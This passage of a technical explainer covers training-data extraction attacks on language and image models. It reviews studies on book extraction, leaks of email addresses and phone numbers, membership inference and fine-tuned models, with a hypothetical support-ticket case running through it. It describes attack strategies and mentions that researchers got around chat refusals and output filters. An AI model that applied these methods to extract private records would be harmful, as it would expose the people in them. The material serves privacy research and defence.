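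Most of ChatGPT's output in this state was not copied, and much of it was nonsense. Nasr and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's training set, so they looked for copies by searching for the output in a large collection of text that the company had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the longest of which was slightly over 4,000 characters. Their prompts contained none of the text that came out, so the attack needs no knowledge of the data and can't be aimed at one person, as with generate-and-rank.

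In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen specific books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a book, usually the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text.

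They needed a way to score tens of thousands of words that were close to the original but not identical. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that appear in long matching passages, in the right order:

near-verbatim recall = words in accepted matching passages / words in the book

A program first finds exact matches between the book and the output. It joins matches separated by no more than two words and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. Next, it joins the remaining matches across gaps of up to ten words and discards any under 100 words. Two matching 70-word stretches separated by five altered words would therefore count as 140 words, while a lone 90-word stretch would not count. The measure misses some real copying, but it is unlikely to count a coincidence.

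Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request directly. The researchers had to circumvent refusals by the other two, and they also worked around output filters in later requests, including Gemini's. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest accepted passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
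| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

This novel was an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most experiments extracted 10% or less of a book. No model produced any of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, or of a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers had added as a control because it was too recent to be in the training data. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

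Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and stress that the results don't support comparing how much the models have memorized. GPT-4.1's figure in the table is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

The results are specific to the products as they were in 2025, and the four companies have since released newer models. The researchers told the companies about the attack and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended in December 2025, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

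The experiments are weak evidence about support tickets. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized, according to an earlier study, and anyone can look up a famous novel's first sentence. Varga's ticket has neither many copies nor a published opening. The experiments do show that a chat product's ordinary behaviour is a poor measure of what its model has memorized.

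### Image generators

Image generators also memorize training data. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a caption steers the process. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, even with the same caption.

A diffusion model usually generates different images from the same caption. The attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generates many images from one caption and looks for ones that are almost identical. If many are, the model is probably reproducing a picture from its training set. Attacks on text models use the likelihood score for the same purpose.

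*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts an attack in which researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated examples in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images for each. They then searched the resulting 175 million images for groups of near-identical ones. Across Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, they recovered just over a hundred training images, including company logos and photographs of identifiable people. One prompt containing only a woman's name returned her photograph from the training set.

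The researchers needed so many attempts to extract a hundred images mainly because they did not know which captions would work. Someone who already has the right caption may need to generate only a few images, so the low yield does not mean the risk is negligible. The yield is also a poor guide to how easily rarer pictures can be extracted, because the researchers chose the examples most likely to succeed.

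*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* describes a more controlled experiment with 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The researchers generated about a million images without captions and compared them directly with the training set. They recovered 1,280 different training images, about 2.6% of the 50,000 in the set. An outside attacker couldn't repeat this procedure, because it requires the images they want to recover. The paper also reports that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

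### Language models that fill in blanks

Diffusion also works for text. A diffusion language model starts with a passage in which some or all tokens are blank and fills in the blanks over several steps, in any order. It can use the words after a blank as well as those before it, which a left-to-right model can't do directly.

Diffusion language models seem to leak less than left-to-right models when the attacker supplies only the beginning of a passage. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, then fine-tuned both on emails from the energy company Enron. They tested the models on 3,000 passages that contained an email address, and counted an address as extractable if 10,000 attempts would give at least a 50% chance of producing it. The left-to-right model leaked 213 addresses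 and the diffusion model at most 16.

The diffusion model leaked more addresses when it filled in the blanks over more steps. It leaked none when it filled them all in at once and 16 when it filled in one token at a time. In LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, the count rose from 9 to 179 with more steps. Luo and colleagues prove that filling in fewer tokens per step can't lower the chance of an exact copy if the order of filling stays fixed and extra correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover.

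Fast settings, which fill in many tokens per step, reveal less of what a model has memorized because they sample those tokens independently. Suppose a model has learned two possible endings for a number, 01 and 47, each with probability 0.5. If it samples both digits at once, it picks the 4 and the 7 independently, each with probability 0.5, so 47 appears a quarter of the time. If it samples the first digit and gets 4, the next digit must be 7, so 47 appears half the time.

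The comparison changes when an attacker has the text on both sides of the secret. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron messages. They then considered an attacker with a redacted copy of the messages, perhaps from a partial leak or a court-ordered release. The attacker replaces the redactions with blanks and asks the model to fill them in.

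LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly. Dream-7B recovered 10.8% and 35.8%. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA-8B recovered only 1.4% and 0.3%, so most of its later successes can't have been guesses from context. For about another 12% of the phone numbers, LLaDA-8B got all but one or two tokens right, which would leave an attacker with a short list of numbers to try.

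Given only the text before the secret, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B recovered 16.3% of the email addresses, compared with 35.9% for the left-to-right model Llama 2 7B. An attacker can also use a redacted copy to extract more from a left-to-right model. The attacker samples several candidates for the missing address, adds the text that follows, and keeps the candidate that makes the whole passage most probable. With 16 candidates, this raised Llama 2 7B's result to about 50%, still above LLaDA-8B's. A redacted copy therefore helps an attacker against both types of model, and these results don't show that diffusion models are more dangerous.

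An attacker can give a diffusion language model the answer from a training example and have it try to reconstruct the question, an attack with no direct equivalent in left-to-right models. Wang and Asokan tested this by fine-tuning LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on pairs of questions and answers, then supplying only the answers. LLaDA-8B reconstructed 3.4% of the questions word for word, and Dream-7B reconstructed 1.8%. If a broadband company fine-tuned such a model on past support conversations, someone with a copy of an agent's reply might recover what the customer had written.

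### What the attacker pays and has to know

The costs below come from very different experiments, so they indicate only the scale of each attack.

| Method | What the attacker already has | Access to the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and rank | A reference model, but none of the training data | Outputs and probabilities | A large set of samples, with 1,800 candidates to check for GPT-2 |
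| Repeated sampling | The text before the secret | Outputs only | About 1/q attempts on average |
| Token-by-token scoring | The text before the secret and a reference model with the same tokens | The top 20 token probabilities | Two model runs for each token |
| Asking a chat product for a book | The opening of the book | Outputs only | From under $1 to about $135 a run |
| Generating images from captions | Captions of heavily duplicated images | Outputs only | 175 million images for Stable Diffusion |
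| Filling in redactions | The rest of the record | A model that can fill in blanks | As little as one completed passage |

Attackers generally need fewer queries the more they already know. Someone who has never seen Varga's ticket may still be able to extract it, because support tickets tend to follow a template. A customer who requests a copy of their own record learns that tickets begin with "Customer", a name and "callback number". They can then combine that wording with names from a public directory to write a plausible prefix for every customer listed there.

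## Telling a real leak from a good guess

An attacker who prompts the assistant with "Customer", a name and "callback number" for each person in a directory will get a phone number almost every time. The assistant has learned from the tickets that digits follow those words, so it outputs digits whether or not it has memorized the right ones. Some of the numbers may be correct even if the assistant hasn't memorized them.

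A model can output a real customer's phone number by luck. Suppose the company's 200,000 tickets came from 200,000 customers with different seven-digit numbers. Of the ten million possible numbers, 2% would belong to these customers, so an assistant that invents 1,000 numbers at random will output about 20 real ones. If a test counts every real number as a leak, even a model that memorized nothing would appear to leak. A much stricter test counts only the number of the person named in the prompt, which a random guess would match once in ten million attempts.

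Many records also follow a pattern. Anyone who knows Varga's name can guess, without a model, that her email address starts with "ilse.varga". The prompt may also contain most of the answer, or a search may have fetched it. When CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026, it alleged that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was still on the screen (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining regurgitation*). An assistant that reads the page can do this even if its model was never trained on the article.

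### Length and held-out text

For ordinary prose, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call the text memorized, because each extra token makes a coincidence less likely. Suppose a model's general knowledge of English gives it an even chance of choosing each correct token. It would match seven tokens, or about five words, once in 128 attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in a quadrillion. Repeated attempts make a coincidence more likely, with a 54% chance of at least one seven-token match in 100 attempts.

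A 50-token match isn't enough to show a leak when the text is predictable. If each correct token has a probability of 0.98, as in a sequence of consecutive numbers, a model that has never seen the passage will produce all 50 correctly 36% of the time.

Researchers deal with this problem by using a negative control, which means running the same test on text that the model can't have seen. Any successes there are false positives. In the book experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, the novel from July 2025 was the negative control. The broadband company could keep 1,000 tickets out of training and prompt the model with the first half of each. If the model completes 30 of 1,000 training tickets and 25 of the 1,000 held-out ones, guessing probably accounts for about 25 of the 30.

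The held-out text has to resemble the training text in every other way, which is hard to arrange. If Varga rang five times and the company held out only one of her tickets, the model could have learned her number from the other four, so the company would have to hold out all of a customer's tickets together. If the held-out text is newer than the training text, it can also be harder to guess because it mentions new products and events, which would make the training text look more memorized than it is.

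### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A 2026 dispute centered on both of these safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. They tested 81 books by 47 authors.

The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at about half its length. They fine-tuned the models to expand such summaries into the original text, then gave them summaries of books that they had left out of the fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, the fine-tuning text came entirely from Haruki Murakami's books, and the test books were by 32 other authors. They collected 100 outputs for every excerpt and calculated:

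coverage = words of the book inside at least one match of five or more words / all words in the book

A match could come from any output and any part of the book. The program removed any part of a match that repeated five or more consecutive words of the summary.

Critics object that a five-word match is too short. Pooling short matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt can produce high coverage without any long copied passage. For Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, the three models' coverage was 25% to 28%, but no single output matched more than 19 consecutive words.

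They also object that the summaries may leak the text. Suppose a ticket reads "her router drops the connection every evening", and its summary reads "every evening the connection drops because of her router". A model can produce the original seven words by rearranging the summary. The program would count them as memorized because the summary contains no five consecutive words of the original.

In a November 2026 revision of the paper, Liu and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by comparing books with unrelated text to measure how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage averaged 0.9% between two unrelated books and 11.1% between a book and the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book, so part of any coverage figure is coincidence. Average coverage in the main experiments was well above this, at 35% when the fine-tuning and test books shared an author and 49% after fine-tuning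 on Murakami. But the control doesn't test for leaks from the summaries, because the models were given summaries of the other book. To test for those leaks, the researchers would need to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

They did check whether summaries with more of the original wording led to longer matches. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, the correlations were all close to zero. This is reasonable evidence that the summaries don't explain the long matches, but weaker evidence about the short ones, since the test used only the longest match for each pair. Also, GPT-4o wrote all the summaries to the same instructions, and the test would miss a clue that nearly all of them contained.

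The revision also breaks down the covered words by the length of the longest match that contains them:

| Length of match | Fine-tuned on the same author | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on others |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Multiplying the bottom row by the average coverage suggests that matches of at least 50 words make up roughly 0.6% of a typical book in the first case and 2.7% in the second. The first objection therefore applies to most of the headline figure.

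For a few books, however, matches of 50 words or more covered much of the text. They covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* for GPT-4o, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* for Gemini. Single outputs from GPT-4o reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Neither luck nor a summary can plausibly explain passages of that length. Given the same summaries before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 words in a row.

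Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, reproduced about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as models fine-tuned on Murakami did. Models fine-tuned on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text from a model's original training data restores access to other memorized text. The long matches fit this conclusion, but the experiment changes only the fine-tuning text, so it can't show how high coverage would be for a book the models had never seen.

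The paper therefore gives good evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show a way to obtain 85–90% of a readable book. The matches are scattered among other text, and someone would need the book to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. The experiments generated about 24,300 books' worth of text, from 100 outputs per excerpt across 81 books and three models.

Even a long match doesn't identify the document that the model learned from. Liu and colleagues searched for the longest extracted passages in two web collections with more than 8 trillion tokens in total. When the search ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, it found all but 13% of the passages over 150 words. An exact search had missed about 90% of them, which seemed to point to complete copies of the books as the source. Pirated book collections contained 80 of the 81 books, so they remain a plausible source,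 but much of the text was also on ordinary web pages. Similarly, if Varga had posted her number on a public page, a model could have learned it from that page instead of her ticket.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

A phone number can never reach 50 tokens, so researchers need another way to rule out guessing. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains. For a prompt p and a piece of personal data s, their overlap score is:

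c(s, p) = length of the longest string of characters shared by s and p / length of s

They first put both texts into a standard form, for example by changing capitals to lowercase and removing spaces and punctuation. The address ilse.varga@example.com then becomes 19 letters. If the prompt contains the name "Ilse Varga", the name supplies nine of those letters in a row, so the overlap is 9/19, or 0.47. For the part before the @ sign alone, the overlap is 1. Phone numbers can overlap with the prompt too. If a page lists the fax number 555-0148 just before the phone number 555-0147, the prompt contains the first six of the seven digits and the model only has to guess the last.

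The researchers collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public web collection on which all three of their models had trained. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an address or number and used greedy decoding. The models recovered few of them:

| Model | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | 1.08% | 0.23% |
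| mGPT3, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | 0.23% | 0.03% |

Most of these successes came from prompts that nearly revealed the answer. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it didn't. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate was close to zero.

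Prompts that gave a person's details, such as their name, but none of the original text worked even less well. The largest model recovered 0.06% of email addresses this way. About 80% of the recovered addresses across the models were Gmail accounts, typically made from the person's name. The few phone numbers recovered were all Russian, and in each case the digits also appeared in the person's email address. In a negative control, the models could also reconstruct personal data from outside their training set when the prompt contained enough of it, which shows that the same clues work without memorization.

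Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the leakage of personal data. This is persuasive for prompts that contain a name or a nearly identical number, but there are reasons not to extend it to every model:

- The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Papers from 2021 and 2024 introduced them, and the largest has 13 billion parameters.
- Greedy decoding misses data that repeated sampling would extract.
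- A model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed. High overlap makes a success poor evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show that the model has memorized nothing.
- The study leaves out fine-tuning, after which a model in Wang and Asokan's experiments recovered far more email addresses from the same prompts.

Luo and colleagues consider generic requests for lists of email addresses or phone numbers a negligible risk, partly because many of the outputs were generic contact details not tied to a particular person. Only 0.28% of the phone numbers from the 13-billion-parameter model were real, but that came to 2,074 numbers. Random digits will also match some real numbers, so a control with made-up numbers would help to interpret the count.

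Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) reach a more worrying conclusion in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took the 200 tokens of English web text before each of 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They gave these passages to seven models, first in English and then translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German.

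The translated prompts often worked, especially with multilingual models. With Italian prompts, Llama 3.2 3B produced 501 correct handles, 91.4% as many as with English prompts. Qwen2.5 7B produced 227 correct email addresses in Spanish, compared with 328 in English. Translated prompts worked less well for phone numbers, and no model produced more than 28.6% of its English count. GPT-J 6B, which was trained mainly on English, dropped from 726 email addresses to 121 in French and from 495 phone numbers to 18.

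Nazare and colleagues searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type and found no exact copies, so the models had probably not trained on the translations. But this doesn't show that the models recalled the personal data from the English originals. A translator leaves names, web addresses and phone numbers unchanged, so an answer that could be guessed from the English prompt can usually be guessed from the Italian one too. The main analysis doesn't measure how much the prompts overlap with the answers, and it includes no records from outside the training data. Nazare and colleagues note that handles often appear near the matching usernames, and handles were the easiest to recover in translation.

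Their paraphrases provide better evidence of memorization. When they reworded the English prompts but kept the meaning, the number of recovered handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original count. Rewording the prompts in another language reduced it to about a tenth. If the models were only guessing addresses from names, rewording should matter less, as long as the names stayed in the prompt. However, rewording may have removed the words just before an address that signal that one comes next. The phone numbers recovered with translated prompts are harder to explain as guesses, since Llama 3.2 3B still produced 111 of them in French and a prompt rarely implies a full phone number. To tell memorization from guessing, researchers would need to sort the results by overlap and repeat the test on records from after the models' training.

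### Membership inference and rare records

In membership inference, the tester already has Varga's ticket and wants to know whether the model trained on it. A low loss isn't enough to show this, since stock phrases also have a low loss.

The likelihood-ratio test compares the record with itself. The tester trains several models on data that includes the ticket and several on data without it, then measures the loss of each one on the ticket. The two groups show what losses to expect in either case. The tester then measures the loss of the model under investigation and calculates:

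Λ = probability of this loss if the ticket was in the training set / probability of this loss if it was not

Suppose the losses on Varga's phone number average 1.5 for models that trained on her ticket and 2.3 for the others. In both groups they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the model under investigation has a loss of 1.6, then:

Λ = exp(−(1.6 − 1.5)² / (2 × 0.4²)) / exp(−(1.6 − 2.3)² / (2 × 0.4²)) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5

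A loss of 1.6 is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if the ticket was in the training set. If the tester knows both distributions exactly, no other test based on the loss can detect more members at the same rate of false alarms.

Training dozens of comparison models is feasible for a small model but takes a great deal of computing for a large one. Tests that need less computing use a single reference model or none, and some compare the model's loss on a passage with how well a compression program shrinks the same text. Luo and colleagues tried eight such tests on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses in 25 languages. They scored each test by the probability that it would rank a random training passage above a random passage from elsewhere, so random guessing would score 0.5. Scores mostly fell between 0.50 and 0.60, and the average for English was 0.525. The researchers also subtracted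 any score below 0.5 from 1, turning 0.48 into 0.52, for example, so random variation around 0.5 could only raise the results.

These weak results come from tests that use little compute, and a stronger test might still detect memorization. An average over all passages can also hide a few records that are easy to identify, so testers often report how many members a test finds at a very low false-alarm rate.

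Even a test with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time if members are rare. Suppose a test detects 10% of the records that were in the training set and wrongly flags 0.1% of those that were not. An attacker applies it to a million candidate records, of which one in a thousand was in the training set:

- The 1,000 members produce 100 correct detections.
- The 999,000 other records produce 999 false alarms.
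- Of the 1,099 positive results, 100 are correct, or about 9%.

The same test would be right 99% of the time if there were equal numbers of members and non-members, as in many benchmarks. The value of a positive result therefore depends on where the candidates came from. An attacker who tests random names from a directory will mostly get false alarms, while one who tests the company's known customers starts with much better odds.

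A correct membership inference result also proves less than a successful extraction, because it shows that the ticket was in the training set but not that anyone could get the phone number out. A tester who already knows that the company trained on Varga's ticket doesn't need membership inference and only has to find out whether the model reveals the ticket's contents.

### How often models copy in ordinary use

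Extraction experiments use prompts designed to make a model reveal its training data. Measuring how often models do so without such prompts requires searching real conversations. The best-known figure, 0.00012%, comes from the lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other news organizations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in discovery, the required exchange of evidence between the two sides. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched them and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying. Dividing 24 by 20 million gives 0.00012%. The figure came up on September 4, 2026, when both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on the case without a trial.

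The news organizations' own experts found similarly low rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* down to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. The first rate would be 22 cases in 20 million conversations. The second would be 0.4 of a case, so it can't be a simple count from the same 20 million. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, one below and one above the usual 37-word minimum.

These rates measure copying that reached users, as a share of all their conversations. Most people don't ask for the text of a newspaper article, and the conversations show only what users received after any refusals or filters. A low rate may therefore mean that the model has memorized little, that few people used prompts that would reveal what it has memorized, or that the safeguards worked. Even at a rate of 0.00012%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 120 cases of copying daily.

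The news organizations' experts also tried to extract articles deliberately, sending more than 250 million prompts to models, including some not available to the public. They got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. The first figure is the share of works that a determined tester could partly extract, so it doesn't contradict the rate for ordinary conversations.

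Neither figure covers a private phone number. An expert can search conversations for published articles, but only someone who holds the tickets can search for Varga's number. The broadband company could check its own chat logs, leaving out numbers that customers had typed themselves. If it found no leaks in a random sample of 20,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.015% (the 95% confidence limit), or 150 leaks per million conversations. The check also would not measure the risk from a stranger who set out to find her number.

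## Models fine-tuned on private records

Most of the extraction results so far concern web text, which people can usually read without attacking a model. The broadband company's tickets were never public, so a stranger who extracts one learns something that no search engine would have shown. Fine-tuning also repeats each ticket, because training usually makes several passes, called epochs, through a small dataset. After four epochs the model has trained on Varga's ticket four times, although the company stored it only once, and deduplication can't remove this repetition.

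The attacker also gets a better reference model if the company started from a published base model. Anyone can download that base model, and it differs from the assistant only by the fine-tuning.

### Recovering half of a fine-tuning set

After three epochs, an attacker with favourable access can recover more than half of a small fine-tuning set, as Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Pandora's White-Box* (2024). They fine-tuned five models on 1,000 passages, about 660 pages of text, and tested 500 of them. For each passage they supplied the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations and kept the one with the lowest value of:

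ratio(x) = loss of the fine-tuned model on x / loss of the base model on x

The table gives the share of passages for which this continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

| Model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
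| Llama, 7 billion | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama chat model, 7 billion | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

Almost nothing came out after one epoch, so guessing can't explain the later successes.

The attacker in this experiment has 50 tokens of the record and the loss of both models, which is more than a chat user would have. Wang and colleagues also tried much shorter prompts. After two epochs, the largest models, given only the first two tokens of a passage, assigned a probability above 0.1 to its next 25 tokens for nearly 30% of the passages. Documents often open with stock phrases, so some of these continuations may be guesses. But a hospital's records might well begin with the patient's name, which an attacker could know. *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, the group's summary from SAFR AI Lab, advises against deploying a model fine-tuned on private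 data without extra protection, such as differentially private fine-tuning or a guardrail against memorized output.

Later work confirms that extraction is feasible for attackers with similar advantages. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) also compares the fine-tuned model with its base and reports extracting data in several domains. In *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), the attacker is one of several organizations that fine-tune a shared model without showing each other their records. The attacker used prompts resembling the text that precedes personal data in its own records, and recovered 23% of another participant's targeted personal data from one model and 29% from a second. Departments that pool their records face the same problem, which is one reason to consider separate models for groups with different permissions.

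Extraction rates are far lower when the attacker sees only the model's text output and knows neither how the records begin nor which base model was used. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models for three epochs on about 5,000 questions and answers in mathematics and coding. They then prompted the models for questions on some 400 topics and collected about 40,000 outputs. This recovered 2.4% of the training questions almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, and 1.9% from Llama 3.1 8B on another dataset. The 50% result also used three epochs, so the attacker's knowledge and access probably explain much of the difference.

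### Which side of the conversation the loss covers

A fine-tuning example for an assistant pairs an input, such as a customer's message, with the reply the model should learn to write. The training program can compute the loss on both or only on the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting the loss to zero for every token outside the reply, and warns that computing it on the input can make a model memorize the input.

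Many companies may be training models to produce users' messages without having chosen to. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common training tools, including Hugging Face's TRL library, included users' messages in the training loss by default. An engineer who left that setting alone would have trained a help assistant to write customers' messages as well as answer them.

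### A booking bot's notes

The output can contain personal data too. A task-oriented dialogue bot, such as one that books restaurants and trains, writes a structured note of the customer's request after each message. The note, called the dialogue state, might read "Restaurant (food=Chinese, area=north)", and a program uses it to search a database. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 task-oriented dialogues, and tried to recover the notes from the model.

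The attacker could send the model any text and see its token probabilities, but had none of the training conversations. In the harder test, the attacker supplied only the words that introduce a note. Ordinary sampling produced 336 correct notes in 10,000 attempts, most with only one or two details. The researchers then ranked the candidates by how much the introductory words raised each note's probability, and 42 of the top 100 were correct.

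In the easier test, the attacker already knew part of a note, perhaps from a debugging log. The researchers simulated this by truncating real notes from the training data. The model completed thousands of them correctly. In the best case, more than 70% of the 100 highest-ranked completions were correct as a whole and in every detail.

The percentages describe the top 100 candidates, so they don't give the share of dialogues that leaked. They also include harmless notes. A note counted as correct if all its details appeared together in any training note, so "Train (day=Friday, people=2)" counts as a success even though anyone could guess it and it identifies no one.

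The researchers also found a source of repetition that a company might overlook. Each note carries forward details from earlier turns, and the training set contains one example per turn. If Varga gives her callback number at the start of a ten-turn chat, it appears in ten training outputs. The researchers suggest training on whole dialogues instead.

The researchers didn't try to extract the customers' own words. They argue that a bot can't memorize these words because it is never trained to produce them.

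### Names that appear only in the inputs

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models memorize such inputs after all. They used three datasets in which personal data appeared in the inputs but not in the outputs:

- about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model had to classify;
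- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it had to extract facts about tumours;
- 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which it had to write a follow-up plan.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, and others used models with up to 12 billion parameters. The attacker supplied the 50 tokens before a name and took the model's most probable continuation.

Fine-tuning raised the recovery rate on the financial documents from 10.0% to 11.3%. Most of the recovery was therefore possible with the base model, and synthetic names such as "John Doe" are easy to guess. Both before and after fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model recovered no names from the pathology reports and one from the discharge summaries. When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, the total on the summaries rose from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Four repeat runs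 of the fine-tuning gave totals between 29 and 36.

Model size had a mixed effect. Larger models recovered more names even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning sometimes lowered the number recovered, from 51 to 40 for Gemma 3 12B and from 13 to 8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Recovery rates were typically two to four percentage points higher for English and Spanish than for German, Italian and Swedish, with Dutch and French in between. The differences were consistent across three runs, but they come from the synthetic documents, where guessable names could produce the same pattern.

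Szep and colleagues conclude that memorization of inputs is a persistent risk, but some of their evidence is too weak to support this. In one test, they prompted the model to "recover" a document and counted any name that occurred anywhere in the discharge summaries. The fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names, but the base model, which had presumably never seen these private records, produced 17,282. Most of the matches must therefore come from something other than memorization, such as common names or names already in the prompts. Their better evidence is that fine-tuning made the model much more confident about the correct name tokens, though this could also be because it learned where names usually occur in a letter.

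When a model learns text from its inputs, the simplest explanation is that the training loss covered the inputs as well as the replies. Szep and colleagues used TRL's training program but don't state whether their loss covered the inputs. If it did, the result is ordinary memorization. Even when the loss covers only the reply, the input still affects how the weights change, because the model uses it to predict the reply. For example, if one surgeon's patients always return after 14 days, linking the surgeon's name to that plan lowers the loss. The model would then learn to associate the name with the plan, which is less than being able to recite the name.

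### A number that the model can copy

What the input contains also decides whether a model memorizes a secret in the output. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions. They computed the loss only on the outputs. Among the 10,003 training examples they placed repeated copies of 64 made-up records, each with a customer's name and a four-digit code in the output. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others it read "[redacted]". The researchers then hid the code from the trained model and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by probability. They summarized the rank r of the true code as its exposure:

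exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(r)

The maximum is 13.29, for a code in first place, and a typical random guess scores about 1.

When the code was visible in the input during training, the median exposure was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances, but it reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the code was redacted. The models trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the input, and when given a different code there, they copied the new one every time.

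The size of each training step may explain this. In the earlier example with ten scores, each step raised the correct digit's score by one minus that digit's probability. If the model can copy the digit from the input, the digit's probability may already be 0.99, so the step is 0.01. If the input doesn't reveal the digit and its probability is 0.1, the step is 0.9, and the model can lower the loss only by storing the digit.

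Partial redaction can therefore be worse than none. If the company masks phone numbers in customers' messages but leaves them in the agents' replies, such as "We'll call you on 555-0147", the assistant can no longer copy the number from the message and has to memorize it to predict the reply. The same applies if the agent took the number from a billing screen and it never appeared in the message.

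Anyone who uses made-up records to audit a model needs to imitate these details. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that a code's exposure depends on how often the other test records appear. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every test record appeared four times, but reached the maximum exposure when some of the others appeared more often.

### LoRA and the number of epochs

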